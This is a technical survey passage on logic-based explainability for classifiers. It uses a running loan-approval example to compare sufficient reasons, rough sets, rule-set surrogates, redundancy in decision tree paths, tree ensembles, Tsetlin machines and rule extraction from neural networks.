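To be approved, an applicant must meet every requirement in this version but only one of the alternatives in the list. The two are equally long.

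For A, the special problem has a single answer, "E and H", with length 3. "E and no D" has length 4 because of the negation. The shortest explanation of A's approval is therefore "E and H", which the shortest list of approvals leaves out. In general, the shortest explanation for an object need not appear in the shortest description of its class.

Jaakkola and colleagues also allow the formula to differ from the original within a tolerance. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023) applies this idea to data by finding, for each length, a formula with the fewest errors. Its final formulas for three datasets have lengths 6, 8 and 7, and the length-6 formula predicts whether a bank will grant a loan. Keeping formulas short also prevents them from fitting chance patterns in the data.

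If all sixteen applicants in the loan model count equally, the smallest possible error is 25% for formulas of length 1 to 4, 12.5% for lengths 5 to 7, and zero from length 8. At length 5, "E or (D and H)" and "H and (E or D)" both reach 12.5%. The first implies that a job is enough for approval, and the second that a good credit history is required. Both claims are false for the model, and a user who received only one of the formulas could not tell from it that an equally short and accurate formula supports a different conclusion.

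### Finding combinations in a table of objects

So far, the whole function has been available. Three older traditions start instead from a table of objects with known classes. They were developed to learn from data, but one can use them to explain a classifier by filling the class column with its outputs. Suppose an auditor has the model's decisions for five applicants:

| Applicant | Stable employment (E) | Existing debt (D) | Good credit history (H) | Home ownership (O) | Class |
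|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | approve |
| P | yes | no | no | yes | approve |
| Q | no | yes | yes | no | approve |
| R | yes | yes | no | no | reject |
| S | no | no | yes | no | reject |

Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough sets in the early 1980s for classes that the recorded attributes cannot separate exactly. The lower approximation of a class contains the objects whose recorded values occur only in that class, and the upper approximation contains those whose values occur in it at least once. If a bank's file on all sixteen possible applicants recorded only employment and debt, the lower approximation of approval would contain the four with a job and no debt, which corresponds to the class-sufficient condition "E and no D". The upper approximation would contain the twelve with a job or debt, which corresponds to the class-necessary condition "E or D".

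To find out which attributes are worth recording, rough set theory compares every pair of objects from different classes and notes the attributes on which they differ:

| | R (reject) | S (reject) |
|---|---|---|
| A (approve) | D, H, O | E, O |
| P (approve) | D, O | E, H, O |
| Q (approve) | E, H | D |

Telling the classes apart requires at least one attribute from each cell. The discernibility function expresses this by joining the attributes within a cell with "or" and the cells with "and". Here it simplifies to "D and (E or (H and O))", which gives two minimal sets of attributes, called reducts: {D, E} and {D, H, O}. Reducts are minimal hitting sets of the cells, like the sufficient reasons in the previous section. Neither reduct describes the model correctly, because {D, E} omits credit history (H), while {D, H, O} omits employment (E) and includes home ownership (O), which has no effect.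 A table of all sixteen applicants has a single reduct, {E, D, H}, the smallest set of attributes that determines every applicant's class.

The same construction gives rules when applied to only one object's row. A's row simplifies to "O or (E and D) or (E and H)". Inserting A's values gives three rules for approval: "O", "E and no D", and "E and H". No rejected applicant in the table meets the conditions of any of these rules.

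Logical analysis of data, which Peter Hammer and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, uses such rules as its basic unit. A pattern is a conjunction met by at least one object of the class and by no object of the other class in the table. The five applicants yield six patterns for approval that would stop being patterns if any literal were dropped. Three are the model's prime implicants. The other three are "O", "no E and D", and "no D and no H", and the model approves only half of the possible applicants who meet each of them.

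The next step is to select patterns that together cover every approved object in the table. Choosing the fewest literals gives a worse description here. "O or (D and H)" covers A, P and Q with three literals, while the correct description needs four. But the shorter formula agrees with the model on only ten of the sixteen applicants, a fidelity of 62.5%. When the table has few objects, the shortest formula can fit them by coincidence without matching the rule that the model follows.

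Formal concept analysis takes the opposite approach and keeps every attribute value that a group of objects shares. This full set of shared values is called an intent. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes how to classify with intents using the JSM-method, which Viktor Finn proposed in the late 1970s and named after John Stuart Mill. In this method, a positive hypothesis is an intent of positive objects that no negative object has in full.

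In the five-applicant table, A and P share a job, no debt and a home. No rejected applicant has all three, so "E and no D and O" is a hypothesis. A and Q share only a good credit history, which the rejected applicant S also has, so that intent is not a hypothesis. Q's full description is the only other minimal hypothesis. The model approves every applicant who fits either hypothesis, but both contain irrelevant conditions, and together they cover only three of the eight applicants it approves. The intents from this table are too narrow, while the patterns are too broad. With all sixteen applicants in the table, both methods return the three prime implicants.

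Kwuida and Ignatov illustrate how this caution affects new cases with a credit table of four good and four bad applicants, described by gender, age, education and salary. One of the two minimal positive hypotheses is a high salary, and the other is the complete description of one applicant, a middle-aged woman with higher education and an average salary. The negative hypotheses include secondary education. A man with secondary education and a high salary matches both a positive and a negative hypothesis, so he gets no class.

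An older woman with higher education and an average salary gets no class either, because she matches no hypothesis. Shorter patterns would support both classes, since in the table higher education with an average salary occurs only among good applicants, and old age with an average salary only among bad ones. Kwuida and Ignatov regard the option of withholding a class as valuable in medicine and finance, where a wrong decision can have serious consequences.

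### Rule sets that trade fidelity against length

An exact description of a model with many attributes may be too long to read. An alternative is to fit a rule set as a surrogate and decide how much fidelity to give up. In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced interpretable decision sets, which select rules from a large pool of candidates by optimising a weighted combination of accuracy and readability. These rules predicted the true class. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), also by Lakkaraju and colleagues, applied the idea to predicting a black box's outputs instead.

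Their rules have two levels. An outer condition selects a region, and inner rules give the class within it. For the loan model, the outer conditions could be "debt" and "no debt". Two inner rules would test credit history for applicants with debt, and two would test employment for those without. A 2019 version let users choose which attributes appear in the outer conditions.

The 2017 objective counts disagreements with the black box, overlaps between rules, and the number of rules. *How do I fool you?* (2019) lists further measures for the same kind of rule set, including the largest number of predicates in any condition, the total number of predicates, and the number of different outer conditions. The disagreement count includes only objects that some rule covers, so without a reward for coverage, a set with no rules would have a perfect score.

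The four loan rules have no disagreements or overlaps. Adding a fifth rule, "E and H", would create overlaps without covering anyone new, so the objective excludes it. This kind of objective therefore favours the shortest description over the complete one.

The explanation a reader gets depends on how heavily errors and extra rules are penalized. Suppose a rule set must cover all sixteen applicants without overlaps, and its penalty is the number of disagreements with the model plus λ times the number of rules. The exact set has a penalty of 4λ. The employment surrogate from the first section, which has two rules and gets four applicants wrong, has a penalty of 4 + 2λ. A single rule that approves everyone has a penalty of 8 + λ. The exact set has the lowest penalty if λ is below 2. Between 2 and 4, the employment rules tie for the lowest with a pair that uses only credit history. Above 4,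 the best explanation by this measure is that the model approves everyone. The model is the same in every case, and no data determine the right value of λ.

Low coverage has been a problem in practice. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, tested interpretable decision sets on twelve datasets and found that the rules covered only 35% of test cases on average. The remaining cases received a default class. On a census dataset, the rules covered 6% of cases but accuracy was 81%, so almost all of the correct predictions came from the default class, which gives no explanation.

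Antony and colleagues maximise coverage and treat the other aims as constraints. They take candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees and keep those that are accurate and short enough. Their algorithm then repeatedly selects the rule with the largest coverage and discards candidates that overlap with it too much. With about seven rules per dataset, it reached an average coverage of 97% and an accuracy of 85%, compared with an accuracy of 82% for interpretable decision sets. These rules predict true classes, so the figures do not measure fidelity to another model.

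Limits on overlap can also leave part of a class without a rule. Suppose the candidate rules for approval are the three prime implicants, and the algorithm discards any rule that shares more than 40% of its applicants with a selected one. All three rules have the same coverage, so the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. If it picks "E and no D", it discards "E and H", keeps "D and H" and covers the class. If it picks "E and H", it discards the other two, because each shares half its applicants with "E and H", and half of the class is left without a rule.

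Overlaps are more serious when the rules assign different classes, which violates the Coherence axiom from the previous section. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that rule learners in well-known toolkits produce such conflicts.

A more recent surrogate method, described in *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), avoids choosing weights in advance. It evolves a population of rule sets by recombining and mutating them, and scores each set on its agreement with a neural network and on its number of conditions. It keeps the rule sets that no other set beats on one score without losing on the other. On a diabetes dataset, when the network was trained on the middle 95% of the data, scoring the number of conditions as well as agreement cut the average number of conditions from about 197 to 10, while accuracy on similar test cases fell from 72.1%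 to 71.3%.

Kodavanti and colleagues' search rewards rules for agreeing with the network, but they report accuracy against the true diagnoses, which was 72.6% for the network and 71.3% for the short rules. Two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on almost 99% of cases, or on as few as 44% if they err on different patients. The figures therefore show that the rules predict diabetes about as well as the network, but not that they describe the network.

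Some of Kodavanti and colleagues' results count against the rules as explanations. On breast cancer cases with extreme values, unlike those in training, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the concise rules were right 92.5% of the time. The rules must have contradicted the network in at least 16.6% of these cases. The researchers present this as evidence that rules generalise better, which is a good reason to use the rules instead of the network, but not to use them to explain it.

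A shorter list of rules can have higher fidelity than a longer one. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which builds its rules from explanations of single objects, reports 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules on Cora, a network of scientific papers. A competing method reached 78.6% with 318 rules. But high fidelity on test cases does not guarantee that the rules match the model on other cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts test fidelity with surrogates that must give the same output as the model for every object in a chosen domain. It also describes hybrid models, in which rules decide the cases in one region and a black box decides the rest. The rules make the actual decisions in their region, so their fidelity there is 100% by construction, and the share of cases they handle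 shows how much of the system they explain.

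## How are explanations read off decision trees and rule-based models?

A decision tree classifies an object by testing one attribute at a time, from the root down to a leaf that gives the class. The usual explanation lists the outcomes of the tests along this path. Any other object with the same outcomes reaches the same leaf, so these outcomes guarantee the class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call them the direct reason for the object's class. The paths to all the leaves of one class, joined by "or", describe that class.

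Local and global explanations can both be read directly off a decision tree, but they depend on the order of its tests, which can differ between trees that compute the same function.

### One model, two trees

Two trees both reproduce the loan table exactly. The first tests debt (D), then credit history (H) for applicants with debt and employment (E) for the rest. The second tests H, then D, then E for applicants without debt.

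| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| A's path | no D, E | H, no D, E |
| Paths to approval | D, H<br>no D, E | H, D<br>H, no D, E<br>no H, no D, E |
| Paths to rejection | D, no H<br>no D, no E | no H, D<br>H, no D, no E<br>no H, no D, no E |

In the first tree, A's path is the sufficient reason {E, no D}, and the approval paths form the shortest description of the class. In the second tree, A's path contains one unnecessary literal. Either H or "no D" can be dropped, leaving {E, no D} or {E, H}, but not both, because employment alone is not enough. The description of approval grows from four literals in the first tree to eight in the second.

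Neither path shows that A has two sufficient reasons. The first omits credit history, and the second does not show which conditions are unnecessary. A might wrongly conclude from the second that taking on debt would have led to rejection.

A tree that tests E and then H gives A the path "E, H" but makes the other approval paths longer. No tree can have all three prime implicants as separate paths, because each applicant follows exactly one path and "E and H" overlaps with both of the others. All of these trees compute the same function, so what guarantees A's approval is the same in each, even though their paths differ.

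### How redundant paths get

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if it would still guarantee the class without one of its attributes. Four of the second tree's six paths are redundant, and half of all possible applicants follow one of these four.

A path can contain any number of redundant answers. Suppose a model rejects every applicant who has at least one of twenty warning signs. Whichever sign a tree tests first, "yes" leads to rejection and "no" leaves the same problem with nineteen signs. Every exact tree thus has a path with nineteen "no" answers followed by a "yes", and the last answer alone guarantees rejection. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of attributes. They also prove that a tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a prime implicant of its class, as in the first loan tree,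 and they expect this to be very rare in practice.

They tested trees from two learning programs on a range of public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, whose trees they limited to six levels, and 46.9% with ITI, an older program whose trees were deeper. In Interpretable AI's tree for a lending dataset, 73% of paths were redundant and covered 80% of the feature space, while its tree for handwritten digits had no redundant paths. The 80% is a share of possible objects, so it does not measure how many real borrowers would get an explanation that is too long.

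In one very deep ITI tree for thyroid data, a path had 40 tests, but the sufficient reasons within it contained only five or six attributes. Some of the difference arises because ITI's trees often test the same attribute several times on one path.

Programs that search for the smallest accurate tree can still produce paths with unnecessary tests. In published examples of these optimal sparse trees, Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of paths contained such tests. One path in a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions has five tests, but two of them (crosses in the top-right and bottom-right corners) are enough to determine the class.

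### Trimming a path

To trim a path, we can compare it with every path that leads to another class and note the attributes on which the two conflict. The trimmed path must keep at least one attribute from each comparison, because otherwise an object could satisfy it and still follow the other path. For A's path in the second tree, the comparisons are:

| Path to rejection | Attributes that conflict with "H, no D, E" |
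|---|---|
| no H, D | H, D |
| H, no D, no E | E |
| no H, no D, no E | H, E |

The path must keep E, which also covers the last row, and either D or H. A's two sufficient reasons are therefore {D, E} and {E, H}. Its contrastive reasons are the smallest conflicts, {E} and {D, H}.

The procedure is the deletion algorithm from the second section, but it uses these comparisons instead of a solver. It runs in polynomial time, and *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already given a quadratic-time test for whether a path is redundant. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, removing the redundancy from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

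For the first tree, trimming A's path cannot produce {E, H}, because the path does not include H. We can find this reason by comparing the rejection paths with all of A's values, since A's good credit history also conflicts with "D, no H". But Izza and colleagues prefer reasons from the path alone, such as "E and no D", because they hold for everyone who reaches the leaf. "E and H" holds only for applicants at A's leaf who have a good credit history.

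A reason taken from a decision path can also keep the path's ranges of values. In one example, a tree for recidivism data is applied to a person aged 20 with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. A reason built from this person's own values would give the age as 20. The trimmed path omits the juvenile record and covers anyone aged 25 or under with two prior offences.

A trimmed path refers to no particular object, so it is also a class-sufficient condition. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) therefore finds a global explanation by starting from the path to any leaf of the class and dropping attributes as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the class. Finding one such minimal condition in a tree takes polynomial time, as it does for a single object.

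Listing every reason for one object can be far harder. Audemard and colleagues trained trees without a depth limit, and those for a lending dataset averaged about 2,600 nodes. The median applicant had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons but only 157 contrastive ones. Each contrastive reason comes from a path to the other class, so there are at most as many contrastive reasons as such paths. A sufficient reason must include an attribute from every contrastive reason, and the number of ways to choose these attributes can grow exponentially.

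Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the literals shared by all of an object's sufficient reasons, which they can find in polynomial time. Among lending applicants, the median number of shared literals was eight, and the median length of a single sufficient reason was 16 literals.

### Decision lists and rule sets

A decision list is a sequence of rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. The dolphin classifier in the first section was one. The loan model can also take this form:

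1. If D and H, approve.
2. Otherwise, if D, reject.
3. Otherwise, if E, approve.
4. Otherwise, reject.

Rule 3 determines A's class. Its stated condition is employment (E), but it applies only if the first two rules don't, so its full condition is "E and no D".

Even the full condition does not give all of A's reasons. Rule 1 approves an applicant with both a job and a good credit history if they have debt, and rule 3 approves them if they don't. {E, H} is therefore a sufficient reason, but it depends on both rules and neither contains it. Only earlier rules that give a different class can prevent the approval, so A's reason need not rule out rule 1.

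Rule 4 has no stated condition. For an applicant without a job or debt, the reason for rejection is "no D and no E", which comes entirely from rules that did not apply. In a long list, later rules depend on more of these unstated conditions, and an earlier conjunction fails if any one of its literals is false. A tree shows these alternatives as separate paths, but in a list their combinations can multiply, so a solver is useful for searching them.

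Rules in an unordered set may conflict. Suppose a bank uses these four:

- If E, approve.
- If D and H, approve.
- If D and no H, reject.
- If no D and no E, reject.

An employed applicant with debt and no good credit history meets both the first rule and the third. The rule set reproduces the loan model exactly if rejection takes priority, but if approval does, it matches the other bank's policy from the previous section, which approves everyone with stable employment.

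A meets only the first rule, so the conflict doesn't arise for A. But A's sufficient reasons still depend on which class takes priority. They are {E, no D} and {E, H} if rejection does, and just {E} if approval does. An explanation that cites only the rule A meets is correct if approval takes priority but incomplete if rejection does. A rule set that leaves some objects uncovered also needs a default class, which creates the same difficulty as the last line of a decision list.

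### Ensembles of trees

Many classifiers combine a large number of trees. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. In a boosted tree model with two classes, each leaf has a number. The model adds up the numbers from the leaves the object reaches, one per tree, and the sign of the sum determines the class. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives both definitions.

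A forest of three small trees can express the loan model. The first tree approves applicants with stable employment, the second those with a good credit history, and the third those with either employment or debt but not both. All three approve A, with the paths "E", "H" and "E, no D". The first tree's path guarantees that tree's vote but not the forest's decision. Joining all three paths guarantees approval but gives the redundant "H, no D, E" again. Approval needs only two votes, which are guaranteed by {E, H} from the first two trees or by {E, no D} from the first and third.

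In a boosted model, a sufficient reason need not secure the support of any fixed group of trees. A worked example in PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, part of the documentation for a Python library that explains tree models, has three trees and fixes two of an object's four attributes. The other two attributes leave four possible cases:

| Case | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
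| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first and third trees each give a negative value in one case, but the total is always positive. Adding each tree's lowest value would give −0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, which wrongly suggests that the class could change. These lowest values never occur together, so a correct check has to cover the trees jointly, which is computationally hard in general. PyXAI offers "tree-specific reasons" as an easier substitute. They use the sum of the lowest values, so they guarantee the class but may include more attributes than necessary.

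The total varies from 0.3 to 0.9 in this example. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the class. Someone who learns that two attributes settled the decision cannot infer that they also settled the model's confidence in it.

### Encoding the vote

To check a reason for a random forest, a solver needs the vote as a logical formula. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, describe the common approach, which adds one auxiliary variable per tree. For the loan forest, the constraints are:

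a₁ ⇔ E  
a₂ ⇔ H  
a₃ ⇔ (E and no D) or (D and no E)  
approve ⇔ a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2

To test {E, H}, the solver fixes both values and searches for an applicant with fewer than two approving votes. It finds none, because a₁ and a₂ are both true. If it fixes only E, it finds an applicant with debt and no good credit history, who gets one vote.

Explaining boosted trees requires accounting for weights as well as votes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of strict constraints while maximising a weighted total. The strict constraints describe the trees' paths, and the weights are the leaf values. To test whether a set of fixed attribute values is sufficient for the object's class, the solver searches for the object with those values that most favours another class. If even this object stays in the original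 class, the fixed values are sufficient. The method can handle numerical attributes because the trees' thresholds divide them into a finite number of intervals.

The method was tested on boosted models with 50 trees per class for 21 datasets, which had 27 attributes on average. Finding one sufficient reason on a laptop took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds, and the search finished for all 3,755 predictions. These reasons had a mean of nine attributes and a median of eight. Contrastive reasons took 0.78 seconds to find and had about two attributes on average. The trees were at most four levels deep, so these times may not carry over to much larger models.

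This approach finds reasons for one object at a time, whereas Ji and Darwiche compile the forest into a formula for each class, without auxiliary variables. They use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts its inputs in order. If approving votes come first, a forest of three trees approves an applicant exactly when the second vote after sorting is an approval. Each comparison outputs the larger and the smaller of two values, which for yes-or-no inputs are their "or" and their "and", so the network can combine the trees' formulas into a single formula. For the loan forest, this formula is equivalent to "(E and no D) or (D and H)".

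Compiling a 100-tree forest for thyroid data into a formula took 0.7 seconds per class and produced about 9,400 nodes. Extracting reasons quickly required a different form, which took 37 minutes per class to produce and had about 293,000 nodes. With that form, listing all the sufficient reasons for an object took 0.03 seconds on average. The compiled formula is an exact global description, but it is far too long for a person to read, so its practical use is to produce local explanations.

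Listing sufficient reasons can still be slow after compilation. For a forest of only 16 trees on radar data with 34 attributes, Ji and Darwiche found an average of 761 sufficient reasons per object, and listing them took 77 seconds.

### Tsetlin machines

A Tsetlin machine also classifies by voting, but it uses conjunctions instead of trees. Half of the conjunctions vote for a class and half against it, and a conjunction votes only if the object satisfies it. The machine assigns the class if the votes in favour at least equal the votes against. During training, simple learning units determine which literals each conjunction includes.

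Reading thousands of conjunctions one by one is impractical, so Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, summarise them with importance scores. With m conjunctions in total, the scores of a literal ℓ are:

global score = (number of conjunctions for the class that contain ℓ) / m

local score for x = number of conjunctions for the class that contain ℓ and that x satisfies

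Both scores come from counting, without sampling or a surrogate, so users can follow them while the machine is still learning.

A machine with four conjunctions can express the loan model. "E and no D" and "D and H" vote for approval, and "D and no H" and "no D and no E" vote against. Adding "E and H" in favour and "no E and no H" against doesn't change any decision, but it does change the scores:

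| Literal | Global score, four conjunctions | Score for A, four conjunctions | Global score, six conjunctions | Score for A, six conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| no D | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| D | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| H | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the four-conjunction machine, A's credit history has a local score of zero, although it belongs to one of A's sufficient reasons. The scores depend on how the machine represents the policy, so another machine with the same policy can have different scores. They also don't show which attributes must occur together. The machine gives debt and no debt the same global score, which shows that both can help an applicant but not that one requires a good credit history and the other a job.

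Blakely and Granmo compared their machine's global scores with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its attributes, on a breast cancer dataset with 30 attributes measured from images of cells. The SHAP values were for a boosted tree model, which had an accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 95.2% for the machine. From plots of the scores and SHAP values, they reported that nearly all of the top ten attributes had similar relative strength in both. The main exception was the largest cell perimeter, which ranked first only under SHAP.

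This is weak evidence that the scores explain the machine correctly. The comparison was visual and covered two different models, so the similarities may only mean that both models learned similar patterns. The disagreement about the perimeter could also come from the models rather than the methods. A fairer test would apply SHAP to the Tsetlin machine itself.

Local scores are useful alongside global ones because the two can differ considerably. In a housing example, Blakely and Granmo found that latitude contributed far more than longitude to the high price predicted for one neighbourhood near Berkeley. The gap between the two attributes was much smaller in the model overall.

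### Do readable models need explaining?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Her central objection was that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and make the original unnecessary. She also disputed the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, citing a decision list that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts.

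Marques-Silva replies that the existence of interpretable models is a common misconception, since even trees, lists and rule sets can give arbitrarily redundant explanations. Rudin's list supports part of this reply. All three of its rules predict re-arrest, so meeting the conditions of any one guarantees that prediction. The list predicts no re-arrest only by default, when no rule applies. For a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence, this default prediction has two sufficient reasons, which combine the single offence with either her age or her sex. Neither reason appears in the list, although a careful reader could work them out.

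Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. Rudin's case for interpretable models rests more on faithfulness, and a redundant path is still faithful because it guarantees the class, whereas a surrogate may give the wrong one. The redundancy results are therefore a reason to trim a path before treating every attribute on it as necessary, but they do not show that a black box with a surrogate is preferable to a tree. Trimming a path takes a fraction of a second.

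Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest for explanations of a whole model. A local explanation can be exact without reproducing the model. For example, {E, H} is an exact reason for A's approval, and solvers can now find such reasons for boosted trees in seconds. But an auditor can inspect the whole lending policy by reading the four-line decision list, and not by reading a collection of correct reasons for individual applicants.

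## How are logical explanations extracted from a neural network?

A neural network has no paths or rules to read off. It consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, two such units are enough for the loan model:

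score = ReLU(E − D) + ReLU(D + H − 1)

The network approves an applicant whose score is above 0.5. The first unit switches on only for applicants with a job and no debt, and the second only for those with debt and a good credit history. Approved applicants therefore score 1 and rejected applicants score 0. For applicant A, only the first unit is on.

A reader can write down the lending policy from these two units. In a trained network, many units usually contribute to each decision, and their weights are not round numbers. Extracting logic from such a network requires deciding what to round off and what to leave out, and either choice can make the result wrong.

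### Rules from units and trees from queries

Early methods translated a network into rules one unit at a time. If every unit is always almost fully on or off, each one behaves like a yes-or-no rule, and the task is to find the combinations of inputs that switch it on. Until the early 1990s, the usual approach was to search subsets of a unit's inputs. The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so the search has to be limited. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, limited it to a manageable number of rules and still got about 300 for each of two molecular biology problems.

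They noticed that many of these rules were variants of a single "at least three of" rule, like those in the third section. Their own method, MofN, looks directly for rules of the general form "at least M of these N conditions".

Suppose a trained loan unit has weights of 4.1 for debt (D), 3.9 for a good credit history (H) and 0.1 for home ownership, and switches on when the sum exceeds 6. MofN groups similar weights and replaces them with their average, which is 4.0 for debt and credit history. It then removes groups that cannot affect the outcome. Debt and credit history together contribute 0, 4 or 8, so the 0.1 for home ownership never decides whether the sum exceeds 6. After retraining the biases to compensate for these changes, MofN writes the unit as a single rule, "2 of {D, H}".

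The extracted rules were readable partly because Towell and Shavlik built each network from an expert's rules, with a unit named after each intermediate conclusion, and then trained it on examples to correct those rules. The names remain valid only if training does not change what the units respond to, which Towell and Shavlik found was usually the case. Units in a network that starts from random weights have no such names. Many small weights can together switch a unit on or off, so leaving them out can make the extracted rules miss some cases and wrongly cover others.

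TREPAN, the method of Craven and Shavlik described in the first section, ignores the units and grows a decision tree from the network's answers to queries. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each test divides the training objects further. TREPAN can generate as many new objects as it needs for any branch. It always expands the node with the highest value of

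reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of objects that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. TREPAN's tests can also take the M-of-N form, which keeps the trees small. To recognise protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN needed ten tests on average, while C4.5, a standard program that learned from the training data alone, needed 155. TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 92.4% of test cases and were slightly more accurate than C4.5's.

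This procedure favours common cases. In the experiments, TREPAN made a node a leaf once it estimated with sufficient confidence that at least 95% of the objects there had the same class. If only one loan applicant in fifty had debt, a single test of employment would meet this standard in both branches, with 99% agreement. TREPAN could then stop before finding the separate rule for applicants with debt.

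Researchers still build on querying a network. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) query networks that have learned people's preferences among recipes. They imitate the answers with logic programs, in which each rule sets a penalty for recipes with certain properties. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so they first reduce the number of attributes with principal component analysis.

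### Truth tables from networks with named inputs

Another approach is to design the network so that its behaviour is easy to put into logic. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, require every input to be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which some understandable predicate holds. They call these inputs concepts. If the raw data are images, a separate network first turns the pixels into degrees for predicates such as "has a striped wing". (Whether these degrees measure what their names suggest is a problem for a later section.)

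The network must also depend on few inputs, or the formulas will be too long. During training, a penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. One design, the μ network, then calculates the size of the weights leaving each input as the square root of the sum of their squares. It divides each size by the largest and removes inputs that score below 0.5. In the two-unit loan network, the sizes are 1 for E, √2 for D, 1 for H and 0 for O. The scores are about 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0, so only home ownership (O) is removed.

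The method rounds the remaining inputs and the network's output to yes or no for every object in the data, which gives a truth table with one row per object. The explanation for an object is the conjunction of all the literals in its row, and the explanation for a class joins these conjunctions with "or", leaving out duplicates.

A's explanation is therefore "E and no D and H", which is as redundant as A's path in the second loan tree. If the data include every kind of applicant, the formula for approval is:

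(E and D and H) or (E and no D and H) or (E and no D and no H) or (no E and D and H).

The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm can simplify the class description. It merges conjunctions that differ in only one literal until only the prime implicants remain, then selects the fewest that cover the class. The result here is the shortest description from the third section, "(E and no D) or (D and H)". This simplified description contains a shorter reason for A's approval than A's own explanation does.

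Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues point out in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) that such a truth table is only empirical, since some combinations may be missing from the data. For example, the table for the five applicants in the third section yields the formula "(E and no D) or (no E and D and H)", which omits applicants with a job, debt and a good credit history because none of the five fits that description. The formula agrees with the model on 14 of the 16 possible applicants, but it wrongly implies that an applicant with debt and a good credit history would lose the loan by finding a job.

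The same problem affects a test in which Ciravegna and colleagues trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones. The ten inputs stated which digit an image showed. The μ network's formula for "even" was that the digit is not one, three, five, seven or nine. Another design produced five conjunctions of ten literals, with one conjunction for each even digit. The two formulas agree on any image that an earlier network identified as exactly one digit. If that network recognises no digit, the short formula still returns "even" but the long one does not. Only ten of the 1,024 possible input combinations contain exactly one digit, so the data contain little evidence about the rest. Querying the network could fill in the missing combinations, but the number of queries doubles with each added input.

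Rounding causes a different kind of error. Suppose the loan network receives degrees, and an applicant scores 0.6 for stable employment, 0.4 for debt and 0.6 for credit history. The first unit gives 0.2 and the second gives 0, so the network rejects the applicant. After rounding, this applicant has the same row as A, whom the network approves. A formula that uses only the rounded values gives both applicants the same class, so it must disagree with the network on one of them.

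### Selecting inputs by entropy

Barbiero and colleagues make the selection of inputs part of training. For each class, they add up the absolute values of the weights leaving input j, which gives a total γⱼ, and turn the totals into shares that sum to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The network multiplies each input by the ratio of its share to the largest share, so inputs with small shares have little influence. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. Entropy is zero when one input has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so a larger λ favours networks that rely on fewer inputs. The truth table includes only inputs whose share is at least half the largest.

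The temperature τ, which the user chooses, affects which inputs remain. Suppose the totals are 1 for E, 2 for D, 1 for H and 0 for O, as in the two-unit network. With a temperature of 2, the shares relative to the largest are 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.37, so the table correctly keeps E, D and H. With a temperature of 1, they are 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and only debt remains. Debt alone does not predict approval, since the model approves half of the applicants with debt and half of those without. In practice, training could adjust the weights to prevent this, but the example shows that an input can fall below the threshold even though decisions depend on it.

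To shorten class formulas, Barbiero and colleagues rank the conjunctions by how many objects they cover, then add them one by one as long as the formula's accuracy on separate data improves. This leaves out conjunctions that fit only a few unusual objects. It could also leave out a genuine but rare rule, as ranking by coverage did in the third section.

### How well the formulas match the networks

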